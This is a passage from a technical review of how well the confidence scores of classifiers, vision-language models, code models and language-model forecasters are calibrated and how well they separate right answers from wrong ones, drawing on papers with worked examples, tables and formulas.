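| Signals | Adult | Bank Marketing | MiniBooNE | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability only | 0.192 | 0.326 | 0.341 | 0.286 |
| Support only | 0.272 | 0.360 | 0.364 | 0.332 |
| All except certainty | 0.303 | 0.419 | 0.383 | 0.368 |
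| All | 0.744 | 0.750 | 0.676 | 0.723 |
| Certainty only | 0.780 | 0.822 | 0.788 | 0.797 |

The certainty signals did better alone than combined with the other signals on all three datasets. With two classes, margin and entropy can both be calculated from confidence, so a ranking that uses only these signals depends on confidence alone and can't locate a region of input.

Yet ranking by confidence, highest first, caught only 2.5 per cent of the confident errors on Adult. Both results can come from the same scores. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model makes 10,000 predictions, with its errors scattered at random at each confidence level.

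| Confidence | Predictions | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 3,000 | 900 |
| 0.92 | 2,000 | 160 |
| 0.99 | 5,000 | 50 |

The model makes 210 errors at a confidence of 0.90 or above, and a reviewer can check 2,000 predictions. A reviewer who starts with the most confident predictions finds about 20 of the 210. Starting with the least confident turns up 600 errors, but none is among the 210 because their confidence is only 0.70. Starting just above 0.90 turns up 160, or 76 per cent, which is close to the result on Adult even though this model has no blind spot.

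The learned ranking can pick out such a band because it combines confidence with entropy. Confidence rises with $c$ and entropy falls, so a weighted sum can peak in between. With natural logarithms, the score

$$2.2\,c - c\ln c - (1-c)\ln(1-c)$$

is highest at a confidence of about 0.90, and a slightly larger weight on confidence moves the peak higher.

The earlier methods lacked this advantage because they were not trained to find errors made with confidence above 0.90. A failure predictor, which learns to predict errors at any confidence, caught none of the confident errors on the Adult dataset. It probably ranked low-confidence predictions first, which is appropriate when the aim is to find errors of every kind.

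On the three strongest datasets, the method therefore probably finds mainly the band of scores just above 0.90. This is an inference from the ablation, because the paper doesn't show the confidence scores of the caught errors. The method's continued advantage at thresholds of 0.85 and 0.95 doesn't rule this out, because a ranking trained for a new threshold can learn a new band.

Cenacchi and colleagues interpret the ablation differently, arguing that high certainty marks where the dangerous region begins, while support and stability help to explain and locate it. However, when they clustered the predictions, the clusters with the most confident errors did not have the expected profile. On Adult, the main cluster consisted of ordinary cases with stable predictions. Its average support was 0.95 out of 1, and the small changes moved its probabilities by an average of only 0.008. The fixed formula,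 which they included to show that the pattern appears without training, caught 18.8% of the confident errors on Adult, slightly fewer than a random selection would.

Nomao and Spambase give better evidence for signals beyond confidence. The stability formula uses no labels and was not trained for any threshold, yet it caught 0.728 and 0.437 of their confident errors, well above 0.20. The researchers did not report a certainty-only ranking for these two datasets, so it is unclear how much of this a band of scores could achieve.

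A more direct test would hold confidence fixed. For example, if the errors are concentrated in particular regions of input, ranking only the predictions with confidence between 0.90 and 0.92 by support and stability should still put the errors near the top.

### Counting the errors a calibrated model would make

The runs averaged 117 confident errors on Adult, 99 on Bank Marketing and 269 on MiniBooNE. After Platt scaling, the expected calibration error (ECE) on these datasets was 0.006, 0.011 and 0.004. These errors are compatible with the low ECE, since even a calibrated model gets up to one in ten predictions wrong at these confidences.

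The errors indicate a calibration fault only if they exceed the expected number, which is the sum of $1-c$ over all predictions with confidence of 0.90 or above. Cenacchi and colleagues do not report that sum. Their ECE of 0.006 limits the excess to at most about 60 errors per 10,000 predictions, unless overconfidence and underconfidence cancel within bins. But the ECE was calculated after Platt scaling, while the error counts appear to use the original confidences, so the limit may not apply to the 117 errors.

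The same comparison could be made for each cluster if the paper reported average confidence as well as accuracy. The main cluster on Adult held 74 per cent of the confident errors, about 86 per run, and 96.8 per cent of its predictions were correct, so a reviewer working through it would find about one error in every 31 cases. At that rate, a cluster with at least 86 errors must contain at least 2,700 predictions. If the average confidence in a cluster of that size was 0.968, a calibrated model would also make about 86 errors. If it was 0.99, a calibrated model would make only about 27, and the cluster would be a strong candidate for a blind spot.

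The main clusters on Bank Marketing and MiniBooNE were 98.0 and 95.5 per cent correct. The main cluster on Phoneme looks more like a blind spot, with an accuracy of 87 per cent and the lowest support of the seven (0.79). If most predictions in that cluster had a confidence above 0.90, the model was overconfident there, but Phoneme has too few confident errors for a firm conclusion.

The researchers also used their signals to weight cases when fitting Platt scaling, giving known confident errors the most weight. The ECE fell by 0.001 to 0.003 on all seven datasets. On Adult, they report that the Brier score also fell, from 0.086 to 0.065. That drop of 0.021 is hard to reconcile with an ECE of 0.006. Platt scaling can remove only the calibration part of the Brier score, and the ECE implies that this part was at most about 0.006, unless errors cancelled within bins.

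### Lowering confidence where a prediction looks unreliable

*Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration* (Gharoun, Khorshidi and colleagues, 2025) also uses a case's neighbours, but to change its confidence instead of its place in a queue. The paper uses images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with features from two pretrained networks, BiT and CoAtNet.

1. For each new image, find the 20 most similar images in a labelled reference set.
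2. Look up the probabilities that the model gave to the true classes of those 20 images, and take a low percentile of them as a local cut-off.
3. Count how many classes reach the cut-off for the new image. If exactly one does, treat the prediction as probably correct. If none or several do, treat it as probably incorrect.
4. Apply ordinary isotonic regression to the first group, and pull the probabilities in the second group towards an even split between all classes.

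Suppose the model gives its two most likely classes probabilities of 0.60 and 0.35. Among difficult neighbours with a cut-off of 0.30, both classes reach the cut-off, so the prediction goes into the "probably incorrect" group. A prediction with a confidence of 0.85 would go into the same group if it had easy neighbours and a cut-off of 0.90, because its confidence would be too low.

For the "probably incorrect" group, the method replaces a probability $p$ with

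$$\beta p + \frac{1-\beta}{C}$$

where $C$ is the number of classes and $\beta$ is a setting between 0 and 1. With 20 classes and $\beta = 0.9$, a confidence of 0.95 becomes 0.86. The formula contains no true labels, so the new confidence does not depend on how often predictions in the group are right.

Most predictions in the "probably incorrect" groups were right, with accuracy ranging from 57 to 67 per cent. These groups contained between 2 and 73 per cent of the test images. Gharoun and colleagues also found that ordinary isotonic regression, fitted to all the images together, was well calibrated within both groups. The model was less accurate on the "probably incorrect" images, but its confidence was also lower, so these groups as a whole were not blind spots.

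The researchers counted a prediction as "certain" if its entropy, scaled from 0 to 1, was below a chosen limit. At limits of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, their method marked fewer wrong predictions as certain than isotonic regression did, for both networks and all three sets of classes. It also marked fewer correct predictions as certain. The table gives results for BiT on CIFAR-100, as shares of all test images.

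| Classes | Method | Entropy limit | Certain and correct | Certain and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Isotonic regression | 0.5 | 70.5% | 10.9% |
| 20 | New method | 0.5 | 58.8% | 4.8% |
| 20 | Isotonic regression | 0.4 | 63.0% | 6.7% |
| 20 | Isotonic regression | 0.3 | 52.3% | 3.2% |
| 100 | Isotonic regression | 0.5 | 61.2% | 16.2% |
| 100 | New method | 0.5 | 53.2% | 11.1% |
| 100 | Isotonic regression | 0.4 | 53.5% | 10.0% |

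At the same limit, the new method more than halved the confident errors on the 20-class task. But isotonic regression with a stricter limit also reduces them. With 100 classes, isotonic regression at 0.4 gave slightly more confident correct predictions than the new method at 0.5, and fewer confident errors. With 20 classes, the new method seems to have a small advantage, since its result lies a little below the line between the two stricter isotonic results. A stricter limit therefore achieves most of the reported reduction without sorting the images into groups.

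These limits also allow predictions that few people would call confident. If a model splits its probability evenly between four of 20 classes, the prediction has a scaled entropy of 0.46. At a limit of 0.5, it counts as certain even though its confidence is 0.25. The results provide little evidence about errors made at a confidence of 0.90 or above.

The new method was less well calibrated than isotonic regression, with a higher ECE in all six combinations of network and task. On the 20-class task with BiT, its ECE was 0.065, compared with 0.020 for isotonic regression. Gharoun and colleagues accept this as a deliberate trade-off because they want doubtful cases to reach a human reviewer. They acknowledge that the method depends on how well it sorts the images and that it adds two settings to tune for each dataset.

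### Automatic search for groups of image errors

With tabular data, a designer can use the columns to describe a group of errors, such as "people over 60 in part-time work". Photographs have no columns, and clusters based on a network's internal features can be hard to interpret. *Domino* (2022) addresses this with cross-modal embeddings, which place images and text in the same feature space. A mixture model then groups the images, taking the classifier's errors into account. Because text lies in the same space, the method can also propose a text description of each group. It needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works on models available only through an online service.

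*Domino* evaluates such searches by whether the classifier performs worse on the groups they return and whether the images in each group belong together. Its method did better than earlier ones in the paper's tests, but the conclusion leaves the search for groups with a weak effect on the classifier to future work.

Neither quality involves confidence, so a successful search can also return groups where the classifier's confidence falls along with its accuracy. Someone looking for blind spots would have to compare average confidence with accuracy in each group, preferably on new images.

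## A vision-language model with two confidence signals

A model that answers in words can supply two confidences for the same answer. One is the number it writes when asked how sure it is. The other comes from the probabilities it assigned to the words of its answer, which a developer can record as the model generates the answer. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) compared the two in models that answer questions about images. On clear photographs, they gave nearly identical reliability diagrams. But the written confidence had an AUROC of 0.49, no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, while the word probabilities had an AUROC of 0.92.

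### How the study worked

Ferdous took 100 photographs of food and asked two models, Qwen2-VL and SmolVLM, to choose the name of each dish from four options. Each model has about two billion parameters. Ferdous gave both models 19 versions of each photograph, the original and 18 damaged copies, which covered six kinds of damage at three strengths. The damage imitated common faults in phone pictures, such as compression, motion blur, glare and low light. The models gave 3,800 answers in all.

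For the stated confidence, the prompt asked for a whole number from 0 to 100. The internal confidence was the average probability of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the answer:

$$c_{\text{int}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Here $x$ is the photograph and question, and $y_t$ is the $t$-th of the answer's $T$ tokens. This average is not strictly the probability that the answer is right. If a dish's name has three tokens with probabilities of 0.60, 0.99 and 0.99, the average is 0.86, but the model gave the whole name a probability of 0.59.

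SmolVLM gave a usable number in only one of 15 trial attempts, so the comparison relies on Qwen2-VL. Qwen2-VL's prompt included a sample reply with a confidence of 85, which may have led it to give nearly the same figure every time.

### What the clear and damaged photographs showed

Qwen2-VL named 99 of the 100 clear photographs correctly. Its stated confidence was 0.90 on almost all of them, so the one wrong answer tied with nearly every correct one. Its internal confidence varied more, and the wrong answer ranked below about 91 of the 99 correct answers. Both confidences were mostly between 0.8 and 1, where the model was almost always right, so both reliability diagrams were close to the diagonal.

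Both AUROCs depend on a single wrong answer, which is weak evidence. On two other versions of the photographs, also with one error each, the stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.39 and 1.00. Ferdous repeatedly resampled the 100 answers and reports a 95 per cent interval of 0.86 to 0.97 for the internal confidence. Resampling can repeat or omit the wrong answer but can't add a different one, so the interval reflects only the variation among correct answers.

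The damaged photographs produced more errors. The error counts below follow from the accuracy on 100 photographs.

| Photographs | Errors | AUROC, stated | AUROC, internal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Strong motion blur | 7 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| Strong loss of resolution | 8 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Moderate low light | 8 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Strong glare | 13 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Severe low light | 78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

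The intervals for the two confidences don't overlap for blur, resolution and moderate low light, which is better evidence of a difference than the clear photographs provide. But the rows are not independent, because they use the same 100 photographs, and one difficult dish may cause errors in several rows. SmolVLM's internal confidence was less useful. Its AUROC was 0.77 on clear photographs, and it was indistinguishable from chance on several kinds of damage.

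Severe low light was a blind spot for Qwen2-VL. Its accuracy fell to 22 per cent, about what guessing would achieve, but its average stated confidence was still 0.87. Its internal confidence fell by only 0.06 and no longer reliably separated right answers from wrong ones. SmolVLM failed in the same way, with an accuracy of 42 per cent and an average internal confidence of 0.84. Ferdous therefore recommends checking the quality of the image before it reaches the model.

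In most conditions, the expected calibration error (ECE) was between about 0.02 and 0.12 for both confidence signals. In severe low light, it rose to 0.650 for the stated confidence and 0.606 for the internal one. When confidence hardly varies, the ECE is the gap between that value and the accuracy. On clear photographs the gap was 0.09, because the model was right 99 per cent of the time and stated a confidence of about 0.90.

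Ferdous also applied temperature scaling to the stated confidence, fitting the temperature on clear photographs. The fitted temperature of 0.5 raised a confidence of 0.90 to 0.988 and reduced the ECE on clear photographs from 0.090 to 0.002. The stated confidence was then almost perfectly calibrated on clear photographs, but it still could not help anyone find the wrong answer. In severe low light, the same temperature raised the ECE from 0.650 to 0.756 because it increased a confidence that was already far too high.

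### Why calibration and discrimination can come apart

A model that is right 90 per cent of the time and always gives a confidence of 0.9 has an ECE of zero. Its AUROC is 0.5, because every comparison between a correct and a wrong prediction is a tie, and a tie counts as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(c^+ > c^-) + \tfrac12\, P(c^+ = c^-)$$

Here $c^+$ is the confidence of a randomly chosen correct prediction and $c^-$ that of a randomly chosen wrong one.

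Models with the same ECE can have very different AUROCs. Of the two calibrated models in the discussion of log anomaly detectors, Model C has an AUROC of 0.5 because its confidence never varies, while Model D has an AUROC of 0.995 because its errors all have low confidence.

Conversely, a model with a perfect AUROC can still make confident errors. If it gives every correct prediction a confidence of 0.99 and every wrong one 0.98, its AUROC is 1, but all its errors are confident errors at any threshold up to 0.98. Someone would have to discover that the useful threshold lies between 0.98 and 0.99.

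AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so a strictly increasing adjustment of a single confidence score, such as squaring it, cannot change the AUROC. Isotonic regression can change AUROC slightly because it often gives different scores the same value, which creates ties.

With two classes, temperature scaling is a strictly increasing adjustment of the confidence, so it preserves the ranking of inputs by confidence. With more classes, it can change that ranking, though each input keeps its predicted label. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) gives an example with three classes.

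| Input | Logits | Confidence at $T=1$ | Confidence at $T=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −2, −3, −3 | 0.576 | 0.411 |
| Second | 0, −0.1, −3 | 0.512 | 0.428 |

The first input has two moderately likely rival classes, and both gain probability when the temperature rises. The second has one close rival, whose probability hardly changes, and one very unlikely class. A system that accepted only its more confident prediction would therefore switch from the first input to the second. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) shows that lowering the temperature can also reorder inputs. In its four-class example, two images have confidences of 0.45 and 0.40, which become 0.59 and 0.77 at a temperature of 0.3. *EpiCaR* (2026) describes AUROC as unaffected by temperature, which is always true with two classes but can fail with more.

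Such reordering seems to matter little in practice. According to *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, temperature scaling can improve the order for only a very small share of inputs.

### The risk-coverage curve

A risk-coverage curve shows how many errors remain if a system declines to answer when its confidence is low, which AUROC does not show. Coverage is the share of predictions the system accepts, and risk is the error rate among them. The curve plots risk against coverage as the system discards predictions one at a time, starting with the least confident.

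In the opening example of 1,000 predictions, 600 had a confidence of 0.95 and included 60 errors, and 400 had a confidence of 0.70 and included 120. If all 1,000 are accepted, the risk is 18 per cent. If a person reviews the 400 less confident predictions, coverage falls to 60 per cent and risk to 10 per cent. Those 400 reviews catch 120 errors, whereas reviewing 400 predictions at random would catch 72 on average.

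If a model has the same confidence in every prediction, its curve is flat on average, because discarding predictions by confidence then amounts to discarding them at random. In the same example, a perfect ranking would place all 180 errors below the correct predictions, so discarding the errors first would bring the risk to zero at 82 per cent coverage.

The area under the curve summarises it, and a smaller area is better. A more accurate model tends to have a smaller area even if its ranking is poor. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) therefore also reports the excess area, which subtracts the area for a perfect ranking with the same number of errors. The most accurate of the paper's four baseline methods was right on 77 per cent of cases, but its AUROC for detecting its own errors was only 0.584.

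Recalibration can greatly improve the ECE while barely changing the risk-coverage curve. *Hallucination-Resistant, Domain-Specific Research Assistant with Self-Evaluation and Vector-Grounded Retrieval* (2025) reports that isotonic regression reduced a research assistant's ECE from 0.325 to 0.164, but reduced the area under its risk-coverage curve only from 0.079 to 0.076.

In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) estimated how many correct answers a model loses by abstaining when its discrimination is imperfect. They simulated a well-calibrated model that answers 25 per cent of factual questions incorrectly and has an AUROC of 0.71. To lower its error rate to 5 per cent, it would have to withhold 52 per cent of its correct answers. With an AUROC of 0.85 it would still have to withhold about 28 per cent, and it would withhold less than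 5 per cent only with an AUROC of 0.95 or higher. Published AUROCs for factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85.

### Programs that fail with high confidence

Programs are a good test of discrimination because running them shows whether they work. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) tested four open code models with seven or eight billion parameters on three sets of Python tasks. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its task. The main confidence measure was again the average token probability.

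They recalibrated this confidence with Platt scaling and isotonic regression, always fitting the adjustment on four-fifths of the programs and applying it to the rest. To see whether the new probabilities were useful, they compared the Brier score with that of a constant forecast equal to the overall pass rate $r$. The result is the Brier skill score:

$$\text{BSS} = 1 - \frac{\text{Brier score}}{r(1-r)}$$

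A score of 1 is perfect, and a score of 0 means the probabilities are no better than the constant forecast. The table shows the effect of Platt scaling.

| Model and tasks | Pass rate | Brier before | Brier after | Skill before | Skill after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama, MBPP+ | 46% | 0.459 | 0.248 | −0.849 | 0.001 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, MBPP+ | 66% | 0.300 | 0.224 | −0.341 | 0.001 |
| CodeLlama, BigCodeBench | 6.5% | 0.856 | 0.061 | −12.926 | 0.001 |

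CodeLlama's average confidence on MBPP+, a set of introductory problems, was about 0.92. A constant forecast of 0.92 would have a Brier score of about 0.46, and a constant forecast of the pass rate, 0.46, would score 0.248. Recalibration therefore did about as much as replacing every confidence with the pass rate would have done. The highest skill for any model and measure was 0.041.

A confidence ranking can be useful even when the skill score is near zero. Of the 38 MBPP+ programs in which CodeLlama was most confident, 25 passed (66 per cent), compared with 46 per cent overall. A forecast of 0.66 for those programs and 0.44 for all the others would still have a skill score of less than 0.02, because the others make up nine-tenths of the set.

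On BigCodeBench, whose tasks require more complex programs, CodeLlama's failing programs had a higher average confidence than its passing ones, 0.956 against 0.943. None of the 285 programs in its most confident quarter passed, though about 19 would have if confidence were unrelated to correctness. The risk-coverage curve therefore rises as the system becomes more selective. For two of the other models, discarding the less confident programs modestly improved results on the same tasks.

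Rathnasuriya and Yang also tried 17 measures computed from generated programs, including disagreement between repeated samples and a language model's verdict. None had an AUROC above 0.70 for detecting failures, and the best measure varied by model and task set. The results may not apply to larger commercial models, which they didn't test.

### Better discrimination with worse calibration

A model can also be better calibrated on one task but discriminate better on another. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) tested Qwen3 4B, a four-billion-parameter language model, on seven tasks. For questions with free-form answers, they had the model answer and then asked it whether its answer was correct. They measured its confidence as the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No".

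| Task | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 92.5% | 0.069 | 0.773 |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 54.2% | 0.255 | 0.829 |

The ECE was nearly four times as high on TriviaQA as on GSM8K, but confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better on TriviaQA. Accuracy explains much of the difference in ECE, because overconfidence can add at most the error rate to the ECE, and the error rate was about 0.075 on GSM8K and 0.46 on TriviaQA.

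Someone who used ECE to choose a task to automate would pick the mathematics. That may be the right choice, because the model makes far fewer errors on it. But if people are meant to catch the errors that do occur, TriviaQA is the better choice by AUROC.

### How reinforcement learning can raise confidence

Xie and colleagues found that the confidence of several models bunched near 0 or 1, and attributed this to their training. Language models first learn to predict text by minimising log loss. Developers then often use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. For mathematics and code, a program can check each answer and give a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise.

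The two methods favour different probabilities. Suppose that on some kind of question, answer A is right 60 per cent of the time and answer B 40 per cent, and nothing in the question shows which. If the model gives A a probability of $p$, then

$$\text{expected log loss} = -0.6\ln p - 0.4\ln(1-p)$$

$$\text{expected reward} = 0.6\,p + 0.4\,(1-p) = 0.4 + 0.2\,p$$

The log loss is lowest at $p = 0.6$, the true frequency, but the reward keeps growing until $p = 1$. A model earns the most reward by always giving answer A, which puts its probability for A far above A's accuracy. Reinforcement learning moves toward this result gradually, because each update raises the probability of answers that did better than average. The same reward does not encourage declining to answer, because "I don't know" earns zero, just like a wrong answer.

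Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, measured the change while training Qwen3-8B on mathematics in this way. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Accuracy improved, but the part of the ECE that comes from overconfident bins rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The researchers also claim to prove that the highest reward requires the model to put all its probability on a single response. But when a question has several correct responses, spreading the probability among them earns the same reward, so the proof shows only that putting it all on one response is among the best solutions.

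The experiment by Xie and colleagues provides less clear evidence. They trained Qwen3 4B further on the same seven tasks with three methods. Two of these were supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on correct example answers with log loss, and preference optimisation, which trains it to favour the better of two answers.

| Further training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
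| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| Preference optimisation | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Reinforcement learning slightly lowered the ECE in this test and left the AUROC almost unchanged, although the paper's abstract describes it as degrading the reliability of confidence. Xie and colleagues attribute the lower ECE to accuracy rising closer to the model's confidence, which was already near 1. The original model had already been trained with reinforcement learning, so the experiment cannot show how calibration changed when it was first applied. It does show that supervised fine-tuning can correct much of the miscalibration on tasks like those in the training data.

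Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, can also change confidence and discrimination independently. In Rathnasuriya and Yang's study, tuning raised OpenCoder's average confidence in failing programs from 0.87 to 0.92 without clearly changing its AUROC. It also made DeepSeek-Coder more confident in failing programs but raised its AUROC from 0.44 to 0.57.

One remedy is to include calibration in the reward. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes a method called RLCR, in which the model states a confidence $q$ with its answer. In a simple version, the reward is 1 for a correct answer, minus the Brier penalty for $q$. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

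$$p - \bigl[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\bigr]$$

This is highest when $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) sets out general conditions for rewards with this property.

In Ma and colleagues' experiments, however, RLCR improved calibration but gave lower accuracy than ordinary reinforcement learning. They argue that when an overconfident model becomes more accurate by making its more confident correct answers more likely, its average confidence also rises, which works against calibration. Their method rewards the reasoning and the stated confidence separately, and each reward adjusts only its own part of the response. On five sets of mathematics problems, it lowered the ECE from 0.435 to 0.128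 and matched the accuracy of ordinary reinforcement learning. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) also argues that developers must train for calibration directly, and reports that accuracy and calibration improved together under such training.

### Errors that register inside the model

Neither a model's text nor its token probabilities reflect everything the network computes. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave five model variants multi-step arithmetic problems and secretly replaced an earlier result with a wrong one. They trained a probe, a logistic regression on the model's hidden representations, to detect the replacement.

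The probe's AUROC was above 0.98 for every variant. It stayed above 0.91 on a type of error, such as a wrong unit, that had been left out of the probe's training. The best measure based on token probabilities reached only 0.57 to 0.69, depending on the variant. When the researchers asked the models to state their confidence, the answers fell at two extreme values, and the error rates at the two were indistinguishable.

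But the probe did only about as well as chance at predicting whether the replacement would make an otherwise correct answer wrong, with an AUROC between 0.47 and 0.53. These figures are imprecise because the replacement lowered accuracy by only 4 to 8 percentage points, which left few such answers to test on. A model's hidden representations can differ when the context contains an error, whether or not the error affects the model's answer.

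Rathnasuriya and Yang found a different internal sign of failure in two code models. In the middle and later layers, the hidden representations of failing programs varied in more independent directions than those of passing ones. They call this evidence exploratory. Longer programs may produce more varied representations, so a fair test would compare passing and failing programs of similar length.

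### Whether discrimination should replace calibration

Yona and colleagues argue that researchers trying to reduce confident errors should stop relying on ECE. To remove errors without losing correct answers, a system needs to identify which answers are wrong, and the average error rate doesn't help with that. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC because the order of stated confidences may be informative even though they are often on the wrong scale. Ferdous recommends AUROC for small vision-language models because their stated confidence hardly varies.

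Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) take the opposite view in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*. They want every benchmark to report calibration alongside accuracy, and found that none of nine reports on recent language models did so. They consider AUROC less useful in practice because it stays the same when a model inflates all its confidences by the same amount. However, one of their main examples describes discrimination. Of two models that are both right 90 per cent of the time, they prefer the one whose confidence distinguishes its errors from its correct answers. Calibration alone does not guarantee this, and they acknowledge elsewhere that a model can bring its ECE to zero by giving its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

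Their case is stronger when mistakes have known costs. Suppose a review costs £1 and always finds any error, while an unreviewed error costs £20. Accepting a prediction with a probability $p$ of being right costs £20 × $(1-p)$ on average, so accepting is cheaper than reviewing only if $p$ is above 0.95. If half of 1,000 predictions have a true probability of 0.99 and the other half 0.80, they contain 105 errors on average.

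| Confidence for the two halves | Calibrated | AUROC | Reviews | Unreviewed errors | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.80 | Yes | 0.75 | 500 | 5 | £600 |
| 0.995 and 0.96 | No | 0.75 | 0 | 105 | £2,100 |
| 0.895 for both | Yes | 0.5 | 1,000 | 0 | £1,000 |

The first two rows have the same AUROC, but the overconfident model costs more than three times as much because both of its confidences are above the threshold. It also costs more than the model that can't distinguish the halves.

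Labelled data would make it possible to find a better threshold for the overconfident model, as a defender of AUROC could point out. Any cut-off between 0.96 and 0.995 would reduce its cost to £600. But choosing one requires knowing how often the model is right on each side of the cut-off, which is a limited form of calibration. A bank that checks payments of very different sizes would need a different cut-off for each size, and calibrated probabilities provide all of them at once.

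Xie and colleagues had Qwen3 4B look up documents whenever its confidence in an answer was below a threshold. With the model's original, uncalibrated confidence, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions on which it searched only from 25 to 31 per cent, because few of its confidence scores were between those values. After supervised fine-tuning, the same change increased the share from 2 to 84 per cent, so an operator could use the threshold to control how often the model searched. Fine-tuning also raised the AUROC on these questions from 0.829 to 0.908, so calibration was not the only thing that improved.

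Poor calibration is usually easier to correct than poor discrimination, since a strictly increasing adjustment fitted to labelled data can turn the second row of the table into the first. In the third row, confidence is constant, so no adjustment to it can separate the two halves. A test for confident errors should therefore measure discrimination, and any system with a fixed threshold also needs calibration.

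Yona and colleagues recommend showing the full trade-off between errors and withheld answers rather than replacing the ECE with AUROC, since a summary can hide how many answers a model must withhold to reach a particular error rate. AUROC can also hide a blind spot. Suppose a model makes 900 correct and 100 wrong predictions. If 95 of the errors rank below every correct prediction in confidence and the other five rank above every correct prediction, the AUROC is 0.95. On the risk-coverage curve, accepting the 905 most confident predictions gives an error rate of 0.6 per cent, but accepting only the top 50 gives 10 per cent, the same as accepting them all.

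## Models tested on events and data they had not seen

A model that is calibrated on its test data can be badly miscalibrated on the data it is later used on. This difference between the two sets of data is called distribution shift. Future events are a strict test of a language model because nobody knew their outcomes when its training ended. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, asked five models to forecast such events. All five were overconfident on average, but the published calibration errors are unreliable because some models seem to have given their confidence in something other than what was intended.

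### KalshiBench

Nel's benchmark, KalshiBench, takes its questions from Kalshi, a regulated US exchange where people trade contracts on real events. Each contract has written rules that determine whether the answer is yes or no. Nel started with 1,531 questions, kept those that closed after 1 October 2025, the latest training cutoff of any model in the test, and drew 300 at random. These covered sports, politics, entertainment and ten other categories, and all closed within 46 days. The answer was yes for 121 of them, so a forecaster who always said "no" would have been right 60 per cent of the time.

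The prompt instructed each model to be calibrated and to give a yes-or-no answer, along with a number from 0 to 100 for its confidence that the answer was "yes". A model that assigns a 95 per cent probability to "no" should write 5. If it writes 95, the analysis treats it as almost certain of "yes", and a correct "no" counts as a severe error.

GPT-5.2-XHigh appears to have done this. It answered "yes" to 69 questions but gave 50 or more for 299. Nel reports that its accuracy was 33.7 per cent on the 104 questions where it gave 90 or more. But the accuracies in that reliability table imply 121 correct answers, which is the number of questions that resolved yes, whereas the model answered 196 correctly. The 33.7 per cent is therefore the share of those 104 questions that resolved yes, and is a poor measure of how often the model was right. The same mix-up inflates the model's expected calibration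 error (ECE) of 0.395. Claude Opus 4.5 was much more consistent. It answered "yes" to 109 questions and gave 50 or more for 123, and its ECE was 0.120.

Other figures in the paper avoid most of the problem, because in them a 5 per cent chance of yes counts as 95 per cent confidence in no.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Difference in points | Wrong when confidence was above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
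| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 73.8% | 4.5 | 20.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 73.7% | 9.4 | 14.7% |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 79.4% | 12.3 | 31.1% |
| GPT-5.2-XHigh | 65.3% | 80.1% | 14.8 | 27.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 81.7% | 16.0 | 32.4% |

Every model was overconfident on average and was wrong more than one time in ten when its confidence was above 90 per cent. The models differ less than the published ECEs suggest.

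Claude missed on 13 of its 56 most confident forecasts, where its probabilities implied about three misses. It gave 20 questions a chance of yes of 90 per cent or more, averaging 94.6 per cent, and 14 of them resolved yes. That count is small, so the 95 per cent interval for the share resolving yes is wide, from 48 to 85 per cent. Even so, a calibrated model would have six or more misses in 20 such forecasts only about once in 2,000 tests. Claude gave the other 36 questions a chance below 10 per cent, and seven of them resolved yes.

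GPT-5.2-XHigh made roughly a hundred predictions above 90 per cent, so the interval for its error rate is about 20 to 37 per cent. The interval for Claude's 56 forecasts is 14 to 36 per cent. The test can't show which model is more reliable when confident. Both intervals are also calculated as if the questions were independent, but a single news event can settle several markets at once, which would make the true uncertainty larger.

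Nel concludes that extended reasoning worsens calibration, since GPT-5.2-XHigh wrote far more text than Claude and had the highest ECE. That comparison depends on the inflated figure, and the two models differ in much more than the length of their reasoning. Only Claude had a better Brier score than a constant forecast of the base rate, but the mix-up also affects the other models' Brier scores.

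### Results from 2026

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 models on 200 private questions. Here, by contrast, more reasoning effort generally improved calibration, as did larger scale. Newer models were not always better calibrated, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

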